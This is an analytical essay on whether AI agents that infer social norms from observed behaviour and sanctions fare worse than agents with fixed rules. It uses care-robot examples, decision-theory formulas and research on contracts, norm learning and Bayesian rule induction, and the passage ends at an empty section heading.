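# Are agents that infer social norms at a disadvantage against agents with fixed rules?

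## What the claim says and which agents it compares

A social norm is a group's shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or not, which members uphold by the way they react to one another. Any reaction that leaves a violator worse off counts as a sanction. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* reports examples from a 2020 talk by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, ranging from a raised eyebrow through fines to prison and exclusion from the community. Scholars disagree about what a norm is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, some identify norms with observable, recurrent patterns of behaviour, while others look only at people's beliefs and expectations about what one should do. The difference matters to a newcomer who has to learn a group's norms, because a newcomer can see how people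 behave but mostly not what they expect.

The claim is that artificial agents that infer the norms of the people they work among are at a disadvantage against agents with fixed rules, because norm-inferring agents, unlike fixed-rule agents, act under uncertainty. A norm-inferring agent estimates the norms in force from the behaviour and sanctions it observes, and acts on the estimate. A fixed-rule agent has rules that its designers chose in advance, and nothing it observes changes them.

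### A care robot's first day

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, describe a robot that looks after an ailing person and should give care if and only if the person wants it. Because the person does not restate this wish at every moment, the robot has to remember whether they last gave or withdrew consent.

Suppose this robot starts work in a home where a yes to help with washing or dressing stands until the resident takes it back. Everyone in the family knows this rule, but nobody has written it down. Next door, a yes covers one occasion only, and a helper who assumes otherwise is scolded. A norm-inferring robot doesn't know at first which rule its home follows. It sees the daughter help her mother up without asking, notices that nobody objects, and judges the first rule more likely. On the first morning it may still ask when it need not,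 or help when it should have asked. A fixed-rule robot starts with one of the two rules and acts on it from the start.

The argument that the norm-inferring robot is worse off runs as follows.

1. A norm-inferring agent is uncertain which norms are in force.
2. Uncertainty leads an agent to make errors, to hesitate, or to be flexible in ways that others can exploit.
3. A fixed-rule agent is free of that uncertainty, and therefore of the errors, the hesitation and the exploitable flexibility.
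4. So a norm-inferring agent does worse than a fixed-rule agent.

The claim combines arguments from several fields. The worry about errors is stated most sharply in economics by Ronald Heiner's reliability condition, a test of when an agent gains by departing from a fixed rule on its own judgment. The worry about exploitable flexibility comes from game theory, where a player known to adjust gives others a reason to stand firm. Machine ethics comes closest to addressing the whole trade-off. Kasenberg and colleagues describe the field's standing challenge as balancing adaptive learning about values against enough stability to uphold ethical standards across contexts, but they argue for norm inference and do not conclude that the learner is at a disadvantage.

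The claim about fixed-rule agents looks like the weakest premise. An agent can easily make errors without being uncertain, because uncertainty is a state of its beliefs, whereas error is a mismatch between what it does and what the norm requires. For example, a robot with the neighbours' consent rule has no doubts but makes an error every morning.

Uncertainty also need not lead to harm, because an agent that allows for being wrong has a reason to ask. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) notes that an agent built to estimate its goal from evidence may value human input that refines the estimate. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has similarly argued that if people try to shut down a system that is unsure what they want, the attempt is strong evidence that it was doing something bad, so the system has more of an incentive to let them (summarised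 in the Alignment Newsletter issue *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*). This assumes that the true goal is among the possibilities the system considers, which Shah thinks will probably not hold in practice. This kind of hesitation takes time but may well be worthwhile.

Not all of a learner's errors come from uncertainty. Kasenberg and colleagues simulated their care robot with inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a reward function, or scoring of outcomes, that would explain observed behaviour. The learner saw 30 demonstrations of correct care, each 30 steps long. In every one of 500 trials it then did the wrong thing in 30 to 70 per cent of steps, giving care without consent or withholding it when the person wanted it. More demonstrations would not have helped, because the learner's description of the world covered only the present step. Without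 a record of the last signal, it could not represent "until she says stop". A designer could add that record by hand, but Kasenberg and colleagues reply that a designer who knows in advance which facts about the past will matter practically knows the norm already. Their own method searches for rules in a logic that can express "until". They acknowledge that the problem is something of a toy, but it shows that a learner can fail because its designers lacked foresight, as fixed rules do.

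### Three opponents

"Fixed-rule agent" can mean at least three things, and in the robot's case they give different answers.

An agent told the norm has the rule that the society actually enforces. If a robot of this kind is in the first home, with the rule that a yes stands until the resident withdraws it, the norm-inferring robot cannot follow that norm any better. At best it catches up, and the gap between them is whatever it lost while learning. The argument is more or less right for this comparison, but only because the comparison gives the other robot the correct rule from the start.

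An agent with preset rules follows rules that somebody chose without knowing the particular society, so they may or may not fit. How it compares with an agent that infers norms depends on how badly the rules fit and how long the agent uses them. Suppose a norm-inferring robot makes twelve mistakes before it settles on the right rule, while a preset rule gives the wrong answer to one request in ten. After 120 requests the two robots have made equally many mistakes, and from then on the preset robot falls further behind. In general, they break even after E/m requests, where E is the number of mistakes the learner makes before it settles and m is the share of requests that the preset rule gets wrong. If m is zero, as it is for an agent that has been told the norm, the learner never catches up. If the robot is only there for a weekend, a mediocre preset rule may be the better choice. This calculation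 assumes that all mistakes are equally serious, that the household's norm doesn't change, and that the learner does settle on the right rule. Each of these assumptions can fail.

Another kind of agent, the committed agent, keeps to its rule so that others will adjust to it. For example, if a robot cleans the hall at eight every morning whatever anyone does, the family learns to keep its shoes and schoolbags out of the way. A norm-inferring robot sees the shoes, concludes that it shouldn't clean at eight, and waits. Although its inference is correct, it gets less of what it wants than the committed robot does. But if the family won't move the shoes, the committed robot runs into them every day. Its success depends on how other people respond, and hardly at all on how accurately its rule describes the existing norm.

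"Disadvantage" can also mean several things. The plainest is a lower payoff, where the agent achieves less of what it or its owner wants, once we count the sanctions it incurs. Another is less predictable conduct. What a norm-inferring robot does depends on what it has seen, so two identical robots may treat a resident's "yes" differently after a month in neighbouring homes, and a factory inspector cannot tell from the software alone what either will do. A third is losing out in competition, where buyers or employers prefer agents with fixed rules and norm-inferring agents become rare.

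An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. A robot that infers norms might make fewer mistakes over a year than one with preset rules and still lose the sale, because families judge by the first week. Predictability also depends on who is predicting. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute account, Hadfield gives the example of a red light. The rule is to stop, but an observer who sees many cars run the light in the middle of the night, with no traffic around, might conclude that this is acceptable. A car that always stops is predictable to a regulator, but at night it may surprise the driver behind it, who expected it to run the light as other cars do.

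### Why an agent would have to infer norms

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers mostly cannot tell every agent the norm, which would be the natural remedy if the agent told the norm does best. Their argument starts from the economics of contracts. A complete contingent contract would specify what an agent earns for every action in every state of the world, and would align the agent's incentives perfectly with those of the person who hired it. Economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that writing such a contract is often impossible. People fail to foresee some circumstances, or thinking them all through would take too much effort. Courts cannot verify some facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a court fill it once they know more. Even a simple order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 has no clause for a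 hurricane that wipes out the crop.

They argue that a reward function is incomplete for much the same reasons. Designers do not think of everything, engineering effort is costly, and nobody yet knows how to put some things into a reward. They therefore consider misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

The main example, taken from earlier work on AI accidents, is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. On the job, it finds a vase of water in its path and knocks it over, because its reward covers only boxes. A human mover with the same contract walks around the vase. Law and custom add implied terms to the written ones, and the mover expects that breaking the vase would mean paying for it, losing the job, getting a bad reputation or feeling ashamed.

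Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that adding a rule about vases would not be enough, because the right action can change while the room stays the same. Perhaps the boxes can all arrive by a deadline only if the machine knocks over the vase. Perhaps they hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and nobody cares about a vase. Or perhaps the vase is sacred, and the patients themselves believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into the machine is "as impossible a task as writing a complete contract", and that designers should instead aim for a machine that can predict which actions the community would sanction, whatever its norms are.

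Copying a society's written rules does not solve the problem either, because the rules people enforce can easily diverge from the rules they announce, as Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) observe in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*. Even a numerical speed limit leaves room for judgment when visibility is poor or children are nearby. Many enforced norms are also hard to guess from their purpose. The paper gives the example of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men make arrows between 1.4 and 1.7 metres long, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. They also make far more than they need: on nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A designer who wrote rules for an arrow-making machine by asking what makes an arrow fly would leave most of this out. Yet the one man who makes his arrows differently, 2.3 metres long and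 with bright feathers, is mocked, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village. The ethnographers treat his arrows as one more sign of his estrangement, so the arrows alone may not explain it. Still, the mockery is evidence of a norm that studying ballistics would not reveal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the term "silly rules" for enforced rules that have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, and they stress that the rules are not silly to the people who keep them.

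In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) applies the point to current AI systems, arguing that static documents such as constitutions are insufficient and that systems should be able to adapt when a society's norms change.

All this weakens the case for the agent told the norm, which outside narrow tasks is a benchmark that hardly anyone could build. The incomplete-contracting argument does less to show that a norm-inferring agent would work well. Rules can have gaps without a learner being able to fill them correctly, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer only as a conjecture that any robust solution will have to draw on norms outside the reward. Their list of reasons for leaving gaps also suggests a rival remedy, since contracting parties often leave the hard cases to a third party. A fixed-rule care robot could similarly stop and phone the daughter whenever its rules run out. Learning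 from data alone is not an obvious cure either. *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, a paper on norm-learning agents, says that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm and that purely data-driven techniques miss it too. It recommends combining those techniques with common-sense inference.

### Shah's case for norm-following AI

Shah is interested in norm inference for a different reason, which is to prevent catastrophe. His essay *Following human norms*, which *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality* also summarises, starts from the view that ordinary progress in AI will teach systems what to do, while the problem of teaching them what not to do is neglected. Other researchers had tried to define what systems should not do directly, for instance with penalties for side effects. Shah proposes that systems learn it by inferring and following human norms,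 while people remain in charge and use AI as a tool. The main attraction is feasibility. Humans infer norms quite well, so the task may be much easier than learning human values in full, and societies already restrain dangerous people through a shared external system of norms that everyone is expected to follow.

Shah acknowledges two drawbacks of norm-following. It is a weaker standard than acting on the right values. Powerful AI would also bring rapid technological change, which might require new norms, and a norm-following system may be unable to create them or adapt to them. This second problem is worse for a fixed-rule agent, so it is not a reason to prefer fixed rules. It does limit what inference can achieve, because an agent cannot infer a norm that nobody holds yet.

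The companion essay *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah 2019) lists a system that infers and follows norms among the alternatives to AI that pursues a single goal over the long term. Shah grants that superintelligent systems would probably be goal-directed by default, for reasons of economic efficiency, and that any alternative would still need to deliver that efficiency. In the comments, Wei Dai argued that goal-directed agents provide efficiency "for free", whereas the alternatives have to achieve both efficiency and safety, and that competitive pressure may push them back towards goal-directed designs anyway. Shah replied that a system with some chance of causing catastrophe is less efficient because of that risk. He hoped developers could be convinced of this, but admitted that they might underestimate the danger or race ahead regardless. He still called Dai's argument a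 significant update.

The competitor in Dai's argument, though, is an agent that pursues a goal, not one that follows fixed rules. Rules that forbid profitable actions slow an agent down whether it inferred them or its designers supplied them. Competition would favour fixed rules over inferred ones only if inference itself took extra time or computing, or led to extra mistakes.

With present systems, inferring social norms probably puts agents at a disadvantage. Shah's optimism rested on how well humans pick up norms, but *NormGym* (2026), a test of how language-model agents learn a community's unfamiliar norms, found that current agents learn norms only from their own violations, not from watching others comply or violate. A care robot with that limitation would have to break a house rule to learn it.

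## When a fixed rule beats uncertain judgment

Suppose a care robot follows a preset rule to ask before every act of help. Sometimes the resident's earlier consent still applies, and asking again only irritates her. The robot could try to recognise those cases and help without asking, but it will sometimes get them wrong. In choosing whether to try, the robot is one agent deciding alone, because nobody is trying to outwit it and the household's norm does not change, though the family may thank it or scold it.

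### Heiner's reliability condition

*The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), by the economist Ronald Heiner, gives a test for when a fixed rule beats case-by-case judgment. Heiner started from the fact that people misread situations and sometimes choose badly even when they read them correctly, whereas economists had usually assumed that people can work out the best action for every situation. People who make such mistakes may do better by ruling out some actions altogether, including actions that would occasionally have been right.

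Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, sets out the test in five quantities. Applied to departures from a rule, they are:

- p, the probability that the moment is right for departing from the rule (Langlois writes π);
- r, the probability that the agent departs when the moment is right;
- w, the probability that it departs when the moment is wrong;
- g, the gain from departing at a right moment, compared with following the rule;
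- l, the loss from departing at a wrong moment, compared with following the rule.

Right moments make up a share p of all occasions. The agent departs on a share r of them and gains g each time, which comes to p·r·g per occasion on average. Wrong moments make up the remaining 1 − p. The agent departs on a share w of those and loses l each time, which comes to (1 − p)·w·l. Using judgment therefore pays only if

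p·r·g > (1 − p)·w·l

or, after dividing both sides by p, g and w,

r/w > (l/g) · (1 − p)/p.

Langlois calls the left side the reliability ratio and the right side the tolerance limit. The ratio measures how well the agent tells right moments from wrong ones. The limit depends only on the situation and rises when right moments are rare or when mistakes do much more harm than successes do good.

Suppose the resident's earlier yes still stands on 30 per cent of occasions, so p = 0.3. Skipping a needless question gains 1 point, and helping without consent loses 4. The limit is then 4 × 0.7/0.3, or about 9.33. A robot that helps without asking on 80 per cent of the occasions when the yes still stands, and on 10 per cent of those when it doesn't, has a ratio of 8, so it should keep asking. If it cuts the 10 per cent to 5, the ratio is 16 and it should use its judgment.

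| Robot | r | w | r/w | Occasions it handles correctly | Average payoff compared with always asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks (preset rule) | 0 | 0 | – | 70% | 0 |
| Uses judgment, less reliable | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 87% | −0.04 |
| Uses judgment, more reliable | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 90.5% | +0.10 |
| Knows when the yes still stands (told the norm) | 1 | 0 | – | 100% | +0.30 |

The less reliable robot handles many more occasions correctly than the robot that always asks, but it still does worse because its mistakes, though fewer, are more serious. Counting errors, as in the earlier break-even calculation for a learner and a preset rule, can therefore make the worse agent look better when some errors matter more than others.

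Rare exceptions are especially hard to justify. If departing from the rule is right only once in a hundred occasions and the payoffs stay the same, the limit is 396. A robot that never misses a right moment and errs at only 1 per cent of the wrong ones has a ratio of 100, far below that limit. This is why Heiner expected people's repertoires to leave out actions that would help under unusual conditions. But higher stakes can offset rarity. If the rare occasion is the resident choking, and immediate help is worth 50 instead of 1, the limit falls to 7.92, and even the less reliable robot's ratio exceeds it.

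A designer can estimate r and w by testing the robot, which is harder to do with a person, but the estimates need to be quite precise. In the main example, the break-even value of w is about 0.086. In 100 test cases where the robot ought to ask, the less reliable robot would wrongly help about ten times and the more reliable one about five times. Chance could easily move either number by two or three.

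### Volatile surroundings and Heiner's critics

Heiner concluded from this condition that if agents become less reliable as their surroundings become more volatile, fewer actions pass the test and behaviour becomes more rule-bound. This contrasts with the more familiar view that rules and habits develop where little changes.

Langlois thinks both are right. In a stable environment, an agent follows a rule because the same action keeps working. When the environment is somewhat volatile, the agent does better by adjusting. When it is very volatile, the agent can no longer adjust reliably and returns to a rule, but a different one. The rule for stable conditions is specialised, while the rule for very volatile conditions is a general action that works tolerably well whatever happens. For the care robot, "a yes stands until she withdraws it" is a specialised rule, and harmful in the wrong home.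 "Always ask" is a general rule, slightly tiresome everywhere but seldom very harmful. An agent with preset rules is therefore a much stronger competitor if its designers chose general ones.

In *Uncertainty, Flexibility, and the Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1991), Langlois and Thomas Miceli compared judgment with fixed rules when the world has two possible states. Suppose the right response to each state earns 3, the wrong one earns nothing, and a general action earns 2 in either state. An agent that identifies the state correctly 80 per cent of the time earns 2.4 on average by using its judgment, more than the general action earns. But if one state occurs 90 per cent of the time, always assuming that state earns 2.7 on average. So judgment has to earn more on average than two fixed rules, one that always takes the best general action and one that always assumes the most common state.

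The general action can also represent finding out which state it is. If a phone call to the daughter always settles this, the robot earns 3 minus a penalty for making the call. If its guesses are 80 per cent reliable, calling is better than guessing as long as the penalty is less than 0.6.

Langlois and Miceli used the same model to criticise Heiner. When they held the agent's reliability constant, more volatility did not make its behaviour more predictable. A reasonably perceptive agent switched between actions more often, as common sense would suggest. Heiner's conclusion also depends on volatility itself damaging perception. Even then, more volatility need not always favour the rule. Suppose one state occurs 90, then 70, then 50 per cent of the time, while the agent's reliability falls from 95 to 65 to 60 per cent. The agent should use its judgment in the first case, follow the rule in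 the second, and use its judgment again in the third, because a fixed guess is then right only half the time. Langlois and Miceli call this "reswitching", though they find it more plausible that agents end up following rules when uncertainty is high.

Heiner answered the first of these points in work published in 1986, which Langlois and Miceli discuss. He defined uncertainty as depending on both the agent's perceptual abilities and its environment, so a harder environment lowers reliability unless perception improves. This makes the argument consistent, but whether a given agent's reliability falls in this way, and how fast, remains an empirical question. Richard Bookstaber and Joseph Langsam had objected to another part of the model in 1985. They argued that the probability that an action is right should depend on what the agent can perceive, whereas Heiner made it depend on the environment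 alone.

Langlois (1998), in *Rule-following, expertise, and rationality*, raises a more basic worry that Heiner's argument may reduce to the familiar point that computation takes time and effort. If the agents were more competent, they would follow rules less and do better. This matters for artificial agents because a fixed rule that outperforms one system's judgment may do worse than a more capable successor's. Langlois also points out that experts follow rules mainly in routine situations, where they don't need to decide each case afresh, and that they learn these rules through imitation and trial and error. A robot that has inferred its household's norm and stopped deliberating about it may therefore behave much like a fixed-rule robot.

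### Good's theorem on free information

Heiner's unreliable agent seems to show that having more options, or trying to use more information, can hurt. A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good (1967) appears to conflict with this. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof and its history. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Someone betting on a horse would surely want to use everything they knew about the race, not just the fact that a champion jockey was riding, but Ayer thought one leading theory of probability could not explain why.

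Good answered that a rational agent never expects to lose by making a free observation before it chooses. Suppose the agent is choosing among acts j and is unsure which hypothesis i is true. It could first make an observation with possible results k. For each act and result, let f(j,k) be the payoff of the act under each hypothesis, weighted by the probability of that hypothesis and result occurring together, and summed over the hypotheses. An agent that chooses without looking must pick one act for all results, so the best it can expect is the largest value of Σₖ f(j,k) for any single j. An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result separately. Therefore

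Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k).

The agent that looks could pick the same act whatever it saw, so it cannot expect to do worse than one that doesn't look. It expects to do better unless one act is best for every possible result.

Suppose the resident holds out her arm on 80 per cent of the occasions when her yes still stands, and on 10 per cent of those when it does not. Without looking, the robot should ask, since helping without asking would have an average payoff of 0.3 − 2.8 = −2.5. If it looks and sees the arm, the chance that the yes still stands rises from 30 to about 77 per cent. Helping is better than asking only above 80 per cent, because a mistake loses four times what a success gains. So an ideal Bayesian, an agent that updates its probabilities correctly and maximises expected payoff, still asks, and looking does not change its payoff. If she holds out her arm on only 5 per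 cent of the occasions when her yes no longer stands, the chance rises to about 87 per cent when the robot sees it. The robot then helps, and it gains 0.10 per occasion on average.

These are the same numbers as in Heiner's example, where the less reliable robot lost 0.04 per occasion because it acted on the signal every time, even though the signal was too weak to justify doing so. Good's agent takes the weakness of the signal into account and chooses to follow the rule. Uncertainty about the norm therefore doesn't put such an agent at a disadvantage against a preset rule that it could adopt itself. It still does worse than an agent told the norm, which earns 0.30.

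The norm-inferring agent can be worse off than the preset one only if at least one of Good's assumptions fails. The main possibilities are that gathering information uses resources, that the agent makes faulty inferences, or that its prior beliefs are wrong.

### Costly information, faulty inference and wrong priors

Good's theorem applies only to free evidence, and Ahmed and Salow note in *Don't Look Now* that evidence is not free if gathering it takes time or means missing opportunities, even if it requires no money. A robot that watches the family for a week before it starts work gives them no help that week. The language-model agents in *NormGym* learned only from their own violations, so they incurred sanctions as they learned. The theorem also assumes that gathering evidence does not affect the events on which the agent's success depends. But a family that notices the robot watching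 may start to behave differently, and information can leave an agent worse off when others choose their actions in response to what it knows.

If gathering information takes time or effort, an agent should do it only while the expected improvement in its decisions outweighs the time and effort required. A preset rule can do better because the stakes are too small to make learning worthwhile. But an agent that can estimate this in advance will adopt the rule itself. It falls behind only if even making that estimate takes significant time or effort, or if it has to learn, for instance because its designers gave it no default.

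Faulty inference is a more serious problem. Ahmed and Salow report that John Geanakoplos (1989) traced failures of the theorem to flaws in how agents process evidence, including taking a signal at face value, wishful thinking and failures of imagination. The care home robot would take a signal at face value if it saw the daughter help her mother up without a word and concluded that nobody needs to ask, when the mother had agreed to it at breakfast. The simulated care robot of Kasenberg and colleagues had a failure of imagination, because it could not represent "until she says stop".

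Ahmed and Salow point out that an agent also has to know beforehand that it will use the evidence correctly. If it expects to misread the evidence, or to act on weak signals as though they were strong, it may be rational to stick to the rule and not look. Heiner's argument is most convincing in such cases.

Ahmed and Salow think the theorem can fail even for an agent with none of these flaws. They imagine an unmarked clock whose hand has 60 possible positions. A person who looks at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position on either side. Before looking, she is offered two bets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the position is odd and the other paying a dollar if it is even. If she doesn't look, she buys neither. If she looks and the hand is at 53, she can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. If she thinks these equally likely, an even position seems twice as probable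 as an odd one, so she buys the bet on even and loses. She would buy the losing bet at every position, and she knows this in advance. The example assumes that she can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is, which philosophers dispute.

A robot could have a similar problem with faint social signals, unable to tell whether it saw a frown or a squint. But in the clock example, the right answer alternates with every small step, so a near miss always gives the wrong answer. Few household norms work that way, and ordinary misreading is probably a much bigger risk to an agent that infers norms.

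A wrong prior can do damage even if every later step is correct. Suppose the robot believes that the resident's yes stands half the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent. Its tolerance limit is then 4 instead of 9.33, so with a reliability ratio of 8 it helps without asking. It expects to gain 0.20 per occasion but actually loses 0.04. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only what the agent itself expects before it looks. Torsell describes a 1931 argument by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson that states the missing condition. Over a series of bets, more evidence is guaranteed not to reduce a rational bettor's actual gains, provided that her probabilities match the real frequencies of the events.

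Wrong priors can affect agents with fixed rules as well as those that infer norms. The designer who chose "always ask" had to guess how often standing permission would make asking unnecessary, and how much unwanted help would upset people. A preset rule beats the robot's judgment when the designer's guess was better than the robot's estimate. That is quite possible, since the designer may have studied hundreds of homes and the robot has seen one for a week. Unlike a preset rule, though, the robot can keep correcting its estimate.

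### When nobody is sure where the line is

So far the robot has had to choose between two actions. Many norms instead set a limit on how much, how loud or how late, and people may know only roughly where the limit lies. Calfee and Craswell studied the corresponding problem in law in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985). They asked how a profit-maximising firm behaves when a court will decide only afterwards what counted as "reasonable".

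Their example is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. Let x be the amount of risk the railway creates. Running more trains or buying fewer spark arresters raises x, which benefits the railway and harms the farmers. L(x) is the expected harm, and x* is the level at which a little more risk would benefit the railway exactly as much as it would harm the farmers. If the law sets the limit at x* and the railway knows this, it chooses x*. If the railway is unsure of the limit, F(x) is the probability that the court will set the limit below x and so find the railway liable.

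If a liable railway pays for all the harm, its incentive at x* depends on the sign of

[1 − F(x*)]·L′(x*) − F′(x*)·L(x*),

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise with x. The first term comes from the chance of getting away with it. With probability 1 − F the railway pays nothing for the extra harm, which tempts it to take more risk. The second term pulls the other way, because each small step back makes it less likely that the railway will have to pay anything at all. If the expression is positive the railway under-complies, taking more risk than is best for everyone. If it is negative the railway over-complies.

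Calfee and Craswell show that uncertainty can lead a firm to over-comply or under-comply even if the court is equally likely to err on either side of x*. Earlier writers had suggested that legal errors distort behaviour only when they are biased in one direction. In the symmetric case, firms usually over-comply, and under-compliance is most likely when the best level of risk is close to zero. Risk aversion strengthens the tendency to over-comply.

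The effect of uncertainty depends heavily on the size of the penalty for a slight breach. Calfee and Craswell also consider a rule under which the railway pays only for the harm above what the limit allowed, so it pays almost nothing when it is just over the limit. The second term then disappears, and uncertainty leads only to under-compliance.

This predicts how an agent will behave if it cares only about how severely it is sanctioned and is unsure where the line is. If a household reacts in proportion to the breach, with a raised eyebrow for a small one and anger for a large one, the agent will tend to overstep. If even a slight breach gets it sent to the garage, it may well stay too far from the line.

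Suppose the robot vacuums in the evening, and the family's limit is equally likely to be any time between eight and ten. Each ten minutes of cleaning earns the robot 5 points until the floor is finished at half past nine. If it runs past the limit, it gets one scolding, however late it stops. After eight, each extra ten minutes raises the chance of a scolding by one twelfth. If a scolding takes away 100 points, those ten minutes lose about 8.3 points on average, more than the 5 they earn, so the robot stops at eight. If a scolding takes away 40, they lose only about 3.3, so the robot continues until half past nine. If someone had told it that the limit was nine, it would have stopped at nine in both cases.

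Designers could reduce the robot's incentive to overstep by having it aim at compliance itself, so that a mild reaction to a breach doesn't make the breach more acceptable. They would still need to decide how bad an accidental breach is compared with a floor left dirty unnecessarily, because a robot that treats every possible breach as a disaster will hardly vacuum at all.

Uncertainty can also hurt an agent that adjusts to it as well as possible. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov explain that an agent that had already chosen its best level of compliance gains very little from adjusting it slightly, but the greater chance of disapproval harms it directly. In their 2017 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they find that more uncertainty about the law or the facts harms firms when larger breaches are more likely to provoke enforcement. They use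 this argument to explain why large companies lobby for clear rules and will accept less favourable ones to get them.

That is good evidence that being told the norm helps. It is weaker evidence for preset rules, because a robot whose designer guessed eight o'clock has a clear rule that may not be the family's. The designer knew only that the limit was between eight and ten, and so had to make the same trade-off between lost cleaning and scoldings. If the norm-inferring robot learns that the limit is between 8:55 and 9:05, it can stop at 8:55 and lose at most ten minutes of permitted cleaning, while the preset robot still stops at eight.

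## How agents infer norms and what the inference costs

The robot needs time to learn the family's vacuuming limit, and while it learns, it may be scolded or infer rules that don't exist. How much it loses compared with an agent told the norm depends on how it learns and how easy the society makes its norms to infer.

### Learning a rule by watching

Suppose the robot needs to know whether it may enter the study while the door is shut. It starts with a probability of 0.1 that the family has a rule against this, since most shut doors in the house aren't meant to keep anyone out. It watches people who might have a reason to go in. It expects them to stay out 95 per cent of the time if there is a rule, and half the time if there isn't, because they have other things to do.

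Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest to apply to odds. The robot's odds start at 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. Whenever somebody stays out, it multiplies them by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. After eight such observations the odds are

(1/9) × 1.9⁸ ≈ 18.9,

which makes the probability of a rule 18.9/19.9, or about 0.95. If somebody walks in, the robot multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, which cancels the effect of three or four people staying out.

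A sanction can be much stronger evidence of a rule than seeing someone comply. If a scolding for going in is 30 times more likely when the rule exists than when it doesn't, one scolding raises the odds from 1/9 to 30/9 and the probability from 0.1 to about 0.77. The robot would have to see about five people stay out to learn as much. The robot can also learn this by seeing someone else get scolded.

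How much the robot learns from watching depends on how often people would avoid the act without a rule. If they would avoid it 90 per cent of the time anyway, each avoidance multiplies the odds by only about 1.06, and the robot needs around 95 of them, with no violations, to become as sure as it was after eight. If nobody in the family vacuums at three in the morning because they are all asleep, their behaviour is no evidence of a rule against it. Watching is therefore least informative about acts that suit a robot but would never occur to a person. To learn those norms, the robot has to ask or be scolded.

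The thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) surveys earlier methods for inferring norms. One is a Bayesian test by Cranefield and colleagues, which calculates the probability that a candidate norm exists. In others, an agent asks its peers to confirm a norm.

### Sixty-eight candidate rules

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, applied this kind of reasoning to many rules at once. Their agents live in a simulated world where they collect apples worth 1 point each. Apples grow back faster where more remain, and more slowly as a nearby river fills with dirt, which the agents can clean up. Each agent has its own territory, and its appearance marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". A newcomer learns this society's norms through Bayesian rule induction.

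1. It starts from a list of 68 candidate rules, which the researchers generated by combining features of the world with numerical thresholds. Prohibitions forbid certain moves, such as stepping onto an apple in someone else's territory. Obligations have a trigger, a goal and a deadline: once the river is more than 30 per cent dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.
2. It gives each rule a prior probability of 0.05.
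3. For each rule, it works out how the other agents would probably act if that rule were in force. It plans from their point of view and assumes that they choose an action a in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the value of the action to them, less any penalty for breaking the rule. They will usually do what is best for them, but not always.
4. It observes what they actually do and updates the probability of each rule separately. An agent that walks around an apple it could have eaten makes a rule against eating it more probable.
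5. It complies with every rule whose probability has reached 0.95. By this standard, the robot outside the study would be just short of the threshold after eight observations and would need a ninth.

The method assumes that everyone else already knows the norms and mostly follows them, so the newcomer doesn't have to work out what each of them believes. The assumption is wrong if the others are still learning too.

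In the main experiment, one newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. Oldenburg and Tan repeated this 13 times, and the newcomer learned most of the norms within 300 steps. It complied because its designers had built in a penalty for breaking any norm it believed was in force, and the researchers note that designers can often give machines an incentive to comply. The newcomer didn't have to break a norm to learn it, and no agent sanctioned another, so its only disadvantage against an agent told the norms was some lost time.

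The newcomer, however, also learned many norms that didn't exist. By the end of the experiment with five norms, it had accepted 83 per cent of the real norms on average, but only 32 per cent of the rules it accepted were real, or roughly four real norms and nine false ones. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, just 6 per cent of the accepted rules were real. Watching for longer didn't solve the problem. A quarter of the way through the five-norm experiment, the newcomer had found only 25 per cent of the norms, but 47 per cent of the rules it accepted were real.

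Oldenburg and Tan found several reasons for the errors. Some false rules came from accidental regularities. For example, the newcomer concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty, because it never saw anyone do so. The others cleaned the river so regularly that it never got that dirty. Such a rule is harmless while the river stays clean, but if the cleaners fell behind, the newcomer would stand still when cleaning was most needed.

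Other false rules overlapped with real ones. For example, a cleaner that must clean whenever the river is more than 30 per cent dirty must also clean when it is more than 40 per cent dirty. The newcomer often accepted both as separate norms. An agent that follows the real rule loses nothing by also believing the redundant one, so the low share of real norms among those it accepted understates how well the newcomer did.

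The newcomer also missed a real obligation. Farmers had to pay the cleaners in apples, but this meant chasing the cleaners, and the farmers often failed. Even after 300 steps, the newcomer gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4. It took the failures as evidence that the norm didn't exist, when it was only hard to follow. A care robot could make the same mistake in a family whose members all think they should phone their grandmother on Sundays but mostly forget.

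### When it is unclear what a sanction was for

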